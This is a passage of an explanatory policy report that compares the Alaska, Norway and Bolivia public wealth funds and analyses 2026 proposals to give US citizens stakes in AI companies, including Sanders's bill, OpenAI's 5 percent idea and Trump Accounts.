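With a fund, families have no shares to sell too cheaply when they need cash, and nobody can gain control of companies by buying out citizens one at a time. But citizens don't control the companies either, because the fund's managers vote the shares. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks policies by how much control they give people over capital. A basic income gives little, because citizens can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public fund gives more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves.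 Universal basic capital generally gives even more, because citizens vote their own shares. But small shareholders' votes had almost no influence in the voucher countries, and Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than individual shares would.

A fund doesn't stop a company's controllers from diverting profits, but it can afford lawyers, and if it owns small stakes in thousands of companies, it loses little when somebody loots one of them.

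A publicly held fund creates a new danger because the government can cut the payout or tell the fund to buy shares in a failing factory to win votes in a closely contested district.

### Alaska's two accounts

In 1976, with large oil revenues about to arrive, Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income must go into it. The fund can invest this money, the *principal*, only in assets that produce income, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment. The investment income goes into a second account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend like other state money.

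The Alaska Permanent Fund's principal has remained intact. The fund began with $734,000 and held $91.9 billion across its two accounts by mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

However, the constitution protects the principal only in nominal dollars, so inflation reduces what it can buy unless the legislature chooses to add enough of the fund's earnings to make up the difference. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reported that the legislature had added none for two years running. A few days later, the same outlet's *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* listed inflation protection among the uses of the fund's earnings, so the legislature may since have made up the missed transfers.

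### The dividend and the veto

Since 1982 the state has paid a dividend to nearly every resident, separately from anything the Alaska Native corporations pay their shareholders. An ordinary law sets the formula:

1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five years and take 21 percent of it, which is slightly more than one average year's income.
2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide by the number of eligible residents.

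For example, if the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $20 billion, the dividend pool would be $2.1 billion, and each of 600,000 people would receive a $3,500 dividend.

The legislature followed the formula for over three decades. In 2016 it again set aside the full amount, about $1.36 billion, but low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the money. The legislature met but did not vote to override him. Each Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

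State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids earmarking state revenue for a particular purpose, but the 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund. The amendment also sent the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that these words let the legislature earmark income for dividends, and that the dividend law had done so. If they were right, the state would pay dividends automatically each year, and the governor would have nothing to veto.

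The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in August 2017 in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. It read the exception as covering only the royalties that go into the fund. Money coming out is ordinary state revenue, so the legislature must approve each year's dividend and the governor can veto it. The judges also found no sign that voters in 1976 thought they were approving anything else. The plaintiffs' side complained afterwards that governors and legislators could now ignore the dividend law, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

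Politicians now negotiate the amount along with the rest of the budget, and Fortune (2025) reports that most lawmakers consider the old formula unaffordable.

| Year | Payment per person | |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After the veto |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | About $1,100 | The governor had proposed $2,350 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Includes energy relief; election year with high oil prices |
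| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

The ordinary dividend for 2026 was the same $1,000 as in 1982, although prices have more than tripled.

Since mid-2018 the state has also drawn a percentage of the fund's value each year to pay for both the dividend and the government. The dividend received a quarter of this draw in 2024, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). In 2026 the draw was about $4 billion. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people were due a $1,000 dividend, so the dividend received only about 15 percent of the draw that year.

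The formula would have paid much more. According to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026), its payout would have exceeded half of the draw by at least $190 million in every year since 2017. For 2026, that implies a payout of at least $2.19 billion, or more than $3,600 a person. Keithley campaigns for a larger dividend, but this part of his case is a calculation.

The missing money pays for schools and roads rather than enriching an oligarch, and it lets Alaska manage without a state income tax. But the benefit is shared less equally than a dividend. At $2,600 a person, a family of four loses $10,400 whether it earns $50,000 or $500,000, while an income tax would have taken far more from the higher-earning family. Nonresidents who work in Alaska lose no dividend but would have paid the tax.

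### Buying out the dividend

In 2026 Walker ran for governor again and proposed to end the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). A person who expects $1,000 a year forever and discounts the future at 10 percent a year would value the dividend and this payment equally. The same person would want about $36,000 if they trusted the state to follow the dividend formula. Years of cuts have therefore made the dividend much cheaper to abolish, even though the fund is larger than ever.

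Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, wants to change the constitutional clause on the fund. He has said he would consider protecting the dividend there as part of a wider deal on taxes and spending. One long-standing idea is to merge the two accounts. At present, if a run of bad years empties the earnings reserve, the state has to stop drawing on the fund. Keithley objects that after a merger the state could keep drawing and spend what is now protected principal. That depends on whether the same amendment caps the draw. A low enough cap would protect the whole fund, including the earnings that the legislature can spend today. Without one, the merger would weaken the protection of principal, which is the only part of Alaska's system that has clearly worked.

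### Norway's fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, commonly called the Oil Fund, held about $2.1 trillion in late 2025, or roughly $375,000 per Norwegian. The state pays its oil and gas revenue into the fund and takes money out through the national budget, so citizens receive the returns as pensions, hospitals and schools rather than as checks from the fund.

Under the spending rule, governments should over time spend no more than the fund's expected real return, which they estimate at 3 percent a year. On $2.1 trillion, that is $63 billion, or about $11,000 per person. Governments may spend more in a recession, and did so during the pandemic. Such a rule matters because a fund of 100 that earns 3 percent after inflation can pay out 3 a year forever, but will be empty in about 24 years if it pays out 6.

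The fund invests only outside Norway. This rule was originally meant to avoid flooding a small economy with money, but it also stops ministers from making the fund rescue shipyards in their districts. The fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Its rules have long capped its holding at 10 percent of the votes in any one company, and its average holding is about 1.5 percent. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund and votes its shares at nearly all shareholder meetings under published principles, usually announcing its votes five days ahead. Slovenia's state funds, by contrast, put people on company boards, and each new government replaced them with its own.

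None of this is in Norway's constitution. The spending rule isn't even a law, only a guideline that most parties have supported since 2001.

### Norway's quarrel over ethics

Parliament can also change the fund's investment rules quickly. For two decades the fund avoided companies that violated its ethical guidelines, with advice from an independent Council on Ethics. In 2025 it sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using the company's machines in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale. The same guidelines might have forced the fund to sell its shares in Microsoft and Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025).

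On November 4, 2025, Norway's minority Labour government proposed pausing the fund's ethical divestments, and parliament agreed the same day, *Norway pauses ethical divestment after US panned targeting of Israel-linked firm* reports. The vote was 85 to 17, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*, and the aim was to keep the fund a broad global index fund.

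A committee proposed permanent rules in October 2026. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and the council would assess the risks but no longer recommend action. The rules would also let the fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies, a proposal to which critics reacted furiously, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The plan goes to public consultation and then to parliament.

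The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* has a point when it objects that the pause makes a sufficiently large company safe from divestment whatever it does. A fund that tracks the world market can't easily sell the market's biggest companies, so its threat to divest is weakest against the most powerful companies. But the dispute has been about which companies to own, and it hasn't threatened Norwegians' claim on the returns.

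### Bolivia's collective fund

Bolivia tried something closer to the voucher programs. In the mid-1990s it brought foreign investors into its oil, telecoms, electricity, rail and airline companies in a program it called *capitalization*. The investors bought newly issued shares, so their money went into the companies, which the state had promised to let them run. They ended up with about half of each company, but the old shares kept their value as long as the investors paid a fair price.

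The state gave its old shares, apart from a portion for the companies' workers, to Bolivians who were adults at the end of 1995. It placed these shares in a Collective Capitalization Fund, run by two private pension managers, rather than handing them out individually. The fund's dividends would finance the Bonosol, a yearly payment to every eligible citizen from age 65 until death. If dividends fell short, the managers could sell shares.

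Officials set the first payment, in 1997, at $248. Gamboa Rivera (2006), in *Evaluación de la sostenibilidad del pago del Bonosol*, compares their assumptions with what happened:

| | Plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People paid in 1997 | 295,000 | 364,000 |
| Value of the fund | $1,675 million | $1,520 million |
| Yearly return, before inflation | About 10% | Less than 5% |

Some of the extra recipients had lied about their age or lived abroad. The payments cost $94 million, about 6 percent of the fund, while dividends brought in $45 million, about 3 percent. The managers borrowed most of the difference from banks at over 11 percent interest, using the citizens' shares as collateral. Based on the actual figures, the fund would have run out in 2015 instead of 2056.

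The regulator told the managers to pay the Bonosol again in 1998 using workers' insurance contributions. They refused, and the payments stopped after one year. A new government replaced the Bonosol with the Bolivida, worth $60, but old people did not receive the first payment until December 2000.

The law behind the Bolivida set aside 70 percent of the fund for people who had been under 50 in 1995. They were supposed to get "popular shares" that they could sell or borrow against, which would have made the scheme much more like a voucher program. They never got these shares, because the state failed to build a register of owners and the companies' shares had no market price. The Bolivida used up all the fund's dividends, including those on the younger people's 70 percent.

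The Bonosol returned after the 2002 election at 1,800 bolivianos, then about $242. To pay for it, the government made workers' retirement accounts buy the collective fund's shares at their 1990s price, although their book value was 76 percent of that. The accounts had been earning over 8 percent a year and the companies earned about 3 percent, so future pensioners were subsidizing current ones.

Gamboa Rivera estimated that the fund could afford a Bonosol of about 700 bolivianos a year for everybody entitled to one. If it paid 1,800 a year, it would run out between 2019 and 2022, before at least half of them had received anything. The estimate depends on the companies' profits, which had recently improved but even in their best year fell well short of what the payment required. He concludes that the Bonosol was always based more on election promises than on calculation.

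### The state takes the shares back

The Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo N° 28701* (2006) transferred citizens' shares in three oil companies to the state oil company without payment. The state promised to replace the lost dividends so that the Bonosol could continue. In April 2007, *Decreto Supremo Nº 29101* gave the pension managers one working day to hand over the shares in ENTEL, the telecoms company, which had made up 38 percent of the collective fund. The decree justified this by pointing out that citizens had never held a share themselves or taken part in a shareholders' meeting.

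That was true, and it made the shares easy to take, because the government needed only to change the name on two managers' accounts. Taking registered shares from three million people would have been slower and probably much less popular.

Old people kept receiving a payment when the Renta Dignidad, a universal old-age pension, replaced the Bonosol in January 2008. It paid 2,400 bolivianos a year, or 1,800 to people with another pension, which matched the old Bonosol. The Government of Bolivia's *Ley Nº 3791* funded it from company dividends and 30 percent of the revenue from a tax on oil and gas. Younger people lost their share in the fund, but the fund was about to run out of money, so the new pension may even have been a better deal for them, as long as the gas revenue lasted and later governments kept the promise.

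### Why the three funds fared differently

| | Alaska | Norway | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the assets | Constitution | Ordinary law and agreement between parties | Ordinary law |
| Protection of the payout | Formula in ordinary law | Spending guideline | Amount in a decree, later in a law |
| Investments | Many kinds, worldwide | Over 7,000 foreign companies | Ten Bolivian companies |
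| Who manages them | A state corporation | The central bank | Two private pension managers |
| What voters get | Yearly cash for nearly all | Public services | Yearly cash from age 65 |

In Alaska, legal protection seems to explain why the same politicians, facing the same budget crisis, cut the dividend but left the principal alone. It explains much less across countries, because Norway has the weakest formal protection and the best record.

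Norway's main advantage is probably that it has, over time, spent no more than its fund could earn, though it exceeded that limit during the pandemic. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so the fund adds to other revenue. Alaska's fund supplied about two-thirds of the money the state could spend freely in the year to June 2026, so the dividend competes directly with other state spending. Bolivia was far poorer, and its fund was worth less than $500 per eligible citizen, so any payment large enough to win votes was likely to be more than the fund could afford.

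Foreign investments also protect a fund. A Bolivian president could nationalize a Bolivian telecoms company by decree, but a Norwegian prime minister has no such power over foreign companies like Microsoft. Private management protected Bolivians less than one might expect, because the managers were independent enough to refuse to pay in 1998 but had no defense against a decree. With only three funds, which differ in many ways, nobody can tell how much each feature mattered.

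### Do voters defend the payout?

Supporters of universal dividends hope that recipients will vote to keep them, and there is some evidence for this. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of Alaskan voters opposed using part of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget. Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, and Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* that candidates promise bigger ones every election year. In Bolivia, the Bonosol came back through an election promise, and its successor continued after the fund ended.

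But this support didn't protect the size of the payments or citizens' ownership of the assets. Seventeen years after the 1999 vote, Alaska's governor halved the dividend and the legislature let him. According to the Government of Bolivia, 67 percent of voters had approved the plan for the state to reclaim citizens' oil shares. Few of them had received anything from those shares, and the state was promising to keep paying the elderly anyway. Voters seem to defend a payment they already get, and to care much less about the formula or who owns the underlying shares.

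Norwegians' stake is less visible because they get services instead of a check, but it may be just as strong. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, Tollersrud (2026) writes that the welfare state now depends completely on the fund's returns and asks whether Norway can still afford its ethical principles. Voters who rely this much on a fund have good reason to punish a government that wastes it, but less reason to object to how the companies it invests in make their money.

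All of this assumes that governments need voters. Trammell and Ho discuss the worry that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because workers could strike, and might not last once machines do the work. They think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labor earns little, above all the elderly. Bolivia's old-age payment fits their point. But the elderly there could still vote, and public ownership alone does not protect a fund from a government that no longer has to care about people's welfare.

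## What stakes in AI companies have been proposed for citizens?

The most detailed proposal is a bill by US Senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies give half of their shares to a public fund. OpenAI has suggested a 5 percent stake, and the Trump administration has discussed putting AI shares into either a public fund or children's investment accounts. As of December 2026, neither idea seems to have led to a law or an agreement. The children's accounts already exist, but they invest in the broad stock market. Supporters of ownership think a later government would find it harder to take away people's shares than to cut a payment. Critics reply that cash gives people more freedom, and that a government with a stake in AI companies has a reason to treat them leniently.

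### Sanders's tax, payable in shares

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI companies trained their models on the books, journalism, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying, so the public should share the wealth. He introduced his bill on June 18, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would work in five steps:

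1. A company that has both AI and other businesses separates them within 90 days. After that, the AI company can't own, lend to or share directors with a business outside AI.
2. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of the total. A company with 1,000 shares issues another 1,000, and an owner who had 10 percent now has 5.
3. The Treasury puts the shares in a public fund.
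4. A commission of seven people votes the fund's shares and chooses its representatives on company boards.
5. Each year Congress may spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on payments to the public or on services such as health care, education and housing.

The fund would get half of every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that founders often hold. Suppose a founder has 100 shares with ten votes each and other investors have 900 with one vote each. The fund would receive 100 new ten-vote shares and 900 new one-vote shares, giving it half of the votes as well as half of the income rights.

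With half of the votes, the fund could block anything that needs a majority. It would hold a majority of the votes cast whenever some other shareholders didn't vote. Sanders described his aim as equal representation on each company's board, but the bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more than half of the board.

The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, rather than earning as much as possible. Its board representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, or work for them for five years after leaving the commission.

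The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that controlled both chambers would write every list, although no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

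### How the fund would keep its half

AI companies often issue new shares to raise money or pay employees, which would soon dilute a fixed holding. If the fund and the private owners each held 1,000 shares and the company sold 200 more to investors, the fund's stake would drop from 50 percent to about 45. The bill prevents this by taxing each later issue in the same way as the first. The company would have to give the fund another 200 shares, bringing it to 1,200 of 2,400.

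This is stronger than a right to buy new shares, because the fund would not need cash. The fund would also still own half of the company if insiders issued themselves shares at a very low price, and the other private shareholders would bear the loss.

However, the rule would make it expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. Suppose the company with 2,000 shares is worth $100 billion and wants another $10 billion. New investors know that the fund will get one free share for each share they buy, so they will ask for about 222 shares, and the fund will get the same number. The company is then worth $110 billion, or $45 million a share.

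| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |

Raising $10 billion would therefore cost the original private owners $5 billion. They would presumably prefer the company to borrow or grow more slowly, but slower growth would also make the public's half worth less.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

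*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5 percent payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

The estimate assumes that investors would value the companies as highly as before, but they probably wouldn't, since half the votes would belong to a commission that may put other goals ahead of profit. According to the press release, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the payments to citizens would still shrink.

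Cash is a more immediate problem. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Other shareholders would receive as much in dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many AI companies spend their profits instead of distributing them. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying he didn't expect dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time".

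The fund could use its votes to demand dividends, but that money would no longer be available for new data centers. If the fund could sell a few shares each year, it could avoid this choice, but its half stake would gradually shrink.

The payment to citizens is also less certain than Sanders's press release suggests. The release says the bill would guarantee that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives, but the bill only authorizes Congress to spend the money, "in such manner as Congress may provide", and doesn't fix how much goes to direct payments or who qualifies for them. Lawmakers would decide this each year, as they do in Alaska.

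BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and records no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a public stake in 2025, before Sanders did, according to The Decoder. A person familiar with the talks told Mueller that Altman early on imagined a cross between Alaska's Permanent Fund and the children's accounts. In April 2026 OpenAI formally proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Fortune (2026).

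In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to contribute 5 percent of its equity (relayed in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Tom's Hardware put the value of OpenAI's own 5 percent at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. That is about $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would pay each person about $6 a year.

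The gift would be larger if every company took part. Sanders estimates that a 50 percent stake in the large AI companies is worth $7 trillion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $700 billion, or about $2,100 a person. Each person would receive about $100 a year. These estimates are probably too high for Altman's plan, because Sanders's bill also covers chip makers, data centers and robot makers.

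Which companies each proposal covers could matter more in the long run than how much it pays. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware, not AI software, to eventually earn most of the profits, and Sanders's fund would also own half of the hardware companies.

OpenAI can offer only its own shares. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mueller reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unreceptive to government stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in July as very preliminary, and no agreement seems to have followed. Even a voluntary gift of shares might need an act of Congress.

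Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also raised the idea of national funds with stakes in AI. According to Mueller, it mentioned "pre-distributive" capital accounts in a June 2026 policy paper. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early so that they earn capital income themselves, instead of taxing the owners later and sharing the proceeds.

### A common fund or a personal account

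The Trump administration has considered both kinds of ownership. Mueller reported in June 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any AI shares into the children's accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. They had not decided.

A 2025 law created Trump Accounts. Children born from 2025 to 2028 get $1,000 from the government, and their families can add more. Bessent told Fortune (2026) that the money goes into a broad index fund and grows for 18 years. He hopes the accounts will teach young people about investing and give them a reason to support capitalism. The lock-up keeps parents who need cash from withdrawing the money, but the children may also need cash once they are adults.

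Hamilton (2026), in *New School economist*, objects that the accounts will widen wealth gaps. The initial $1,000 is projected to grow to only about $4,000, which over 18 years implies a return of 8 percent a year. If a richer family adds $1,000 every year and earns the same return, its child will have about $41,000. The accounts therefore do more for families that already have money to save, even though the government gives both children the same amount.

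Adding AI shares equally to every account would reduce this problem but not remove it. It would also leave out adults, whose jobs are at risk now. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes similar accounts that would hold technology stocks for adults.

Lutnick's option lacks a fund to hold the shares. President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but they dropped the idea later that year amid concerns about the national debt. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that an executive order can't create such a fund. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that as of June 2026 there was no legal mechanism for giving the public a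 stake in OpenAI.

Even so, the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies by December 1, 2026, and Trump had reportedly raised the idea of investing in the chip maker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Citizens have no personal claim on these stakes.

Intel gave the government shares in return for grants, but Rinehart told Mueller that AI companies' high valuations would make the same deal much more expensive. At OpenAI's March valuation, even a 5 percent stake would cost the Treasury $42.6 billion at full price. The Treasury could avoid that expense by relying on gifts, but then the companies would decide how much to give. A tax would solve both problems, but Congress would have to pass it.

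### The proposals side by side

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's 5 percent | Children's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the shares come from | New shares that companies must issue as a tax | A gift from OpenAI and perhaps other AI companies | An index fund buys them with money from the government and families |
| Who holds them | A public fund | Undecided: a public fund or personal accounts | Each child, through an index fund |
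| Can the holder sell? | Payouts can't force a sale; the bill doesn't mention other sales | Not settled | The money stays invested for 18 years |
| Who votes | A seven-member commission | Not settled | The index fund's managers |
| Guard against dilution | One free share for each new share issued to others | Not settled | Nothing beyond ordinary shareholders' rights |
| Who benefits | Congress decides | Every citizen, in OpenAI's April proposal | Children; the $1,000 is for births from 2025 to 2028 |
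| Status in December 2026 | No recorded action since June | No known agreement | Law since 2025 |

All three would benefit only Americans, although AI could replace workers anywhere. Growiec and colleagues note that for people in a country behind the technological frontier, it makes no difference whether the profits go to foreigners or to an AI that owns itself, since the money leaves their economy either way. Their governments can't make American companies issue them free shares, but they could buy shares, as Norway's fund does.

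### Why ownership might be safer than a payment

One argument for shares is that they work as insurance. Suppose a family earns $60,000 in wages and owns AI shares that pay $1,000 a year. If AI disappoints, the shares may pay nothing, but the family still has its wages. If AI takes over most jobs and profits rise twentyfold, the family loses its wages, but the shares pay $20,000. A fixed $1,000 check would stay the same in both cases unless lawmakers raised it.

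The insurance works only if the family owns the companies that end up with the profits. Competition might lower the price of AI services so far that most of the gain goes to customers or chip makers, or foreign companies might take over the market. A broad holding is therefore safer than shares in one company.

A basic income can provide similar insurance if the state ties it to the country's capital income, as Growiec and colleagues suggest. If profits rose twentyfold, the payment would too. The main advantage of owning shares would then have to be political, and it would depend on whether a later government would find it harder to take the shares away than to change the payment formula.

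Trammell and Ho rank policies by control over capital, placing basic income below public funds and personal shares, and pure philanthropy last. Under pure philanthropy, robot owners would keep giving money away because each values the others' cooperation, which depends on giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this.

They think a basic income may rest on a similar arrangement. If one rich person evades taxes today, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. They keep paying partly because they would be punished too if they stopped. The arrangement could last indefinitely, but it could also break down after a shock, or the wealthy might renegotiate it among themselves. People without jobs could not strike to restore it.

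Shares give people a legal claim on a company even if it moves abroad, where their own government can no longer tax it. But shareholders still depend on courts to enforce that claim, and if governments might stop caring about people who don't work, courts might too.

Trammell and Ho therefore extend their scale to a policy that would not depend so heavily on courts. Each citizen would own some valuable machinery, fitted with a device that let the owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then stop production as striking workers can. Trammell and Ho present the idea mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and they acknowledge that putting destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. Control in the other proposals is weak by comparison, since neither a child with an index fund nor a citizen waiting for a check from Sanders's commission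 could stop production.

### The case for cash

Trammell and Ho also explain why a government might prefer to give people money instead of shares. Someone with a basic income can buy voting or non-voting shares, bonds, or a family farm, or she can buy no capital and rely on future payments. A government that gives her shares makes this choice for her. This resembles the older debate over whether to give the poor cash or food stamps.

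They give three reasons why the government might still want to provide the capital itself:

- **People may save too little.** They grew up in a world where they could earn wages and count on the state, so they may not see why they need to own anything.
- **Ownership may protect other people too.** If a few owners of autonomous drones could dominate everyone else, spreading control widely would make the whole society safer. An individual who buys shares gets only a small part of that benefit, so people would buy too few.
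- **A large fund may be cheaper.** It can invest in private companies that small investors can't get into, and it can vote on behalf of millions of people who would struggle to organize.

The first reason supports locking up the shares as well as giving them away, since people who save too little would also sell too early. A milder version would pay cash but forbid people to borrow against future payments, as the United States already does with Social Security.

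The second reason supports shares with votes, but it also raises a problem for Sanders's bill. The bill would take half of the votes at every large AI company, AI chip maker and robot maker and give them to a commission of seven people. It forbids the commission to coordinate the behavior of competing companies and requires public voting records. Still, anyone who fears concentrated control over powerful machines has reason to ask what would happen if a president and Congress of the same party ignored those limits. Personal voting shares would avoid this danger, although small shareholders rarely manage to coordinate their votes.

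### The government as owner and regulator

Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be interested in public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of a company would lose money if it regulated the company strictly or let it fail.

The timing fits this suspicion, since Tom's Hardware reports that the 5 percent idea surfaced days after the US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. But Altman had been raising the idea since 2025, so the delay can't have prompted it. Anthropic's interest in public funds also did not protect it much, because the government imposed export controls on its newest models within days of its policy paper.

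A government stake would create a conflict of interest even if the companies meant well. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. DeHaven makes the same point more broadly, noting that the government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can sue or subsidize them.

The larger the public's stake in an AI company, the harder politicians might find it to defend safety rules to voters. Suppose a safety rule cuts OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $85 billion. A fund with 5 percent of the company would lose about $4 billion, or $13 per American. A loss of this size probably wouldn't change many decisions, since the government already gains from OpenAI's success by taxing profits. A fund with half of the company would lose $43 billion, or $125 per American, and the annual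 payments would fall too.

Sanders's bill includes some protection against this. The commission's goals include public safety, and its directors may put safety ahead of profit. The fund also can't use its money to rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could still pay for a rescue from other revenue. Payments to citizens would still depend on the companies' value.

DeHaven also objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private owners. The bill's rationale is that AI is a public resource too, because it draws its value from humanity's collective writing, art and research. That is a reasonable argument for claiming part of a language model's earnings, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. The argument is weaker for data centers and factory robots, whose value depends much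 less on other people's writing.

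## How far do the voucher cases apply to AI companies?

The voucher cases are a better guide to who would control AI companies, and to whether families short of cash would sell their shares, than to the risk of outright theft. An American who received AI shares today could see the company's audited accounts and usually a public share price, which most voucher holders could not. But founders or special trustees already control the leading AI companies, and people who lost their wages would have as much reason to sell as unpaid Russian workers did. Of the three main designs, a locked personal account invested in a broad index fund seems safest for its owner, though existing accounts of this kind are small.

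Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of public stakes in AI with voucher privatization. Growiec and colleagues come closest when they link universal basic capital to Roemer's coupons, but they draw no lessons from the privatizations of the 1990s. The comparison here is therefore an untested inference from two separate sets of facts.

### Securities law, custody and index funds

Russian managers kept their own companies' shareholder registers, and Czech voucher companies started trading without a prospectus. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish audited accounts and disclose large dealings with its directors and main owners. US funds must also keep their assets with a custodian, so a manager can't easily disappear with them as the sponsors of the St. Petersburg fund did.

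This difference strongly favors AI shares. In a retrospective, the World Bank concedes that it should have paid attention to capital market regulation earlier, instead of putting most of its effort into mass privatization.

Index funds, which buy every share on a published list, would also have solved some Czech problems. Big index funds charge less than 0.1 percent of assets a year, compared with the Czech funds' 2 percent. Their shares couldn't trade for long at 80 percent below the value of their holdings, because large investors could buy the shares and exchange them for the holdings. Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, and Revell's *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026) reports that index funds and retirement plans could soon give many Americans a stake in it. But owning shares this way mostly helps people who already have savings.

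The legal protection also has gaps. A 2026 commentary in Fortune criticizes a proposal by the US market regulator to require less disclosure from companies that list at high valuations. In April 2026, the journalist Echo Wang reported that the rules at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, force some shareholder disputes into arbitration. Arbitration usually makes it harder for small shareholders to sue together.

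### Shares that already have owners

Voucher programs gave away shares that the state owned and wanted to get rid of. AI shares belong to founders, employees, investors and other technology companies. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4 percent, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Owners like these can fight a compulsory transfer in Congress and in court, so citizens would probably get less than half of the shares, or wait a long time for them.

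Once citizens had their shares, though, the other owners could be useful allies. Self-dealing that hurt citizens would also hurt an owner like Amazon, which can afford to sue. The World Bank retrospective says the search for large owners should have started earlier, and suggests that vouchers might have been limited to minority holdings. A 5 percent public stake in an established company would be similar, since citizens would hold a minority of the shares alongside large owners.

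Some of these allies have mixed motives because they are also suppliers. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. If Anthropic overpaid for the equipment, Broadcom would gain much more as a seller than it would lose as a shareholder. Suppliers' contracts also give them rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, though Zinner cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

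### Growing companies and shrinking percentages

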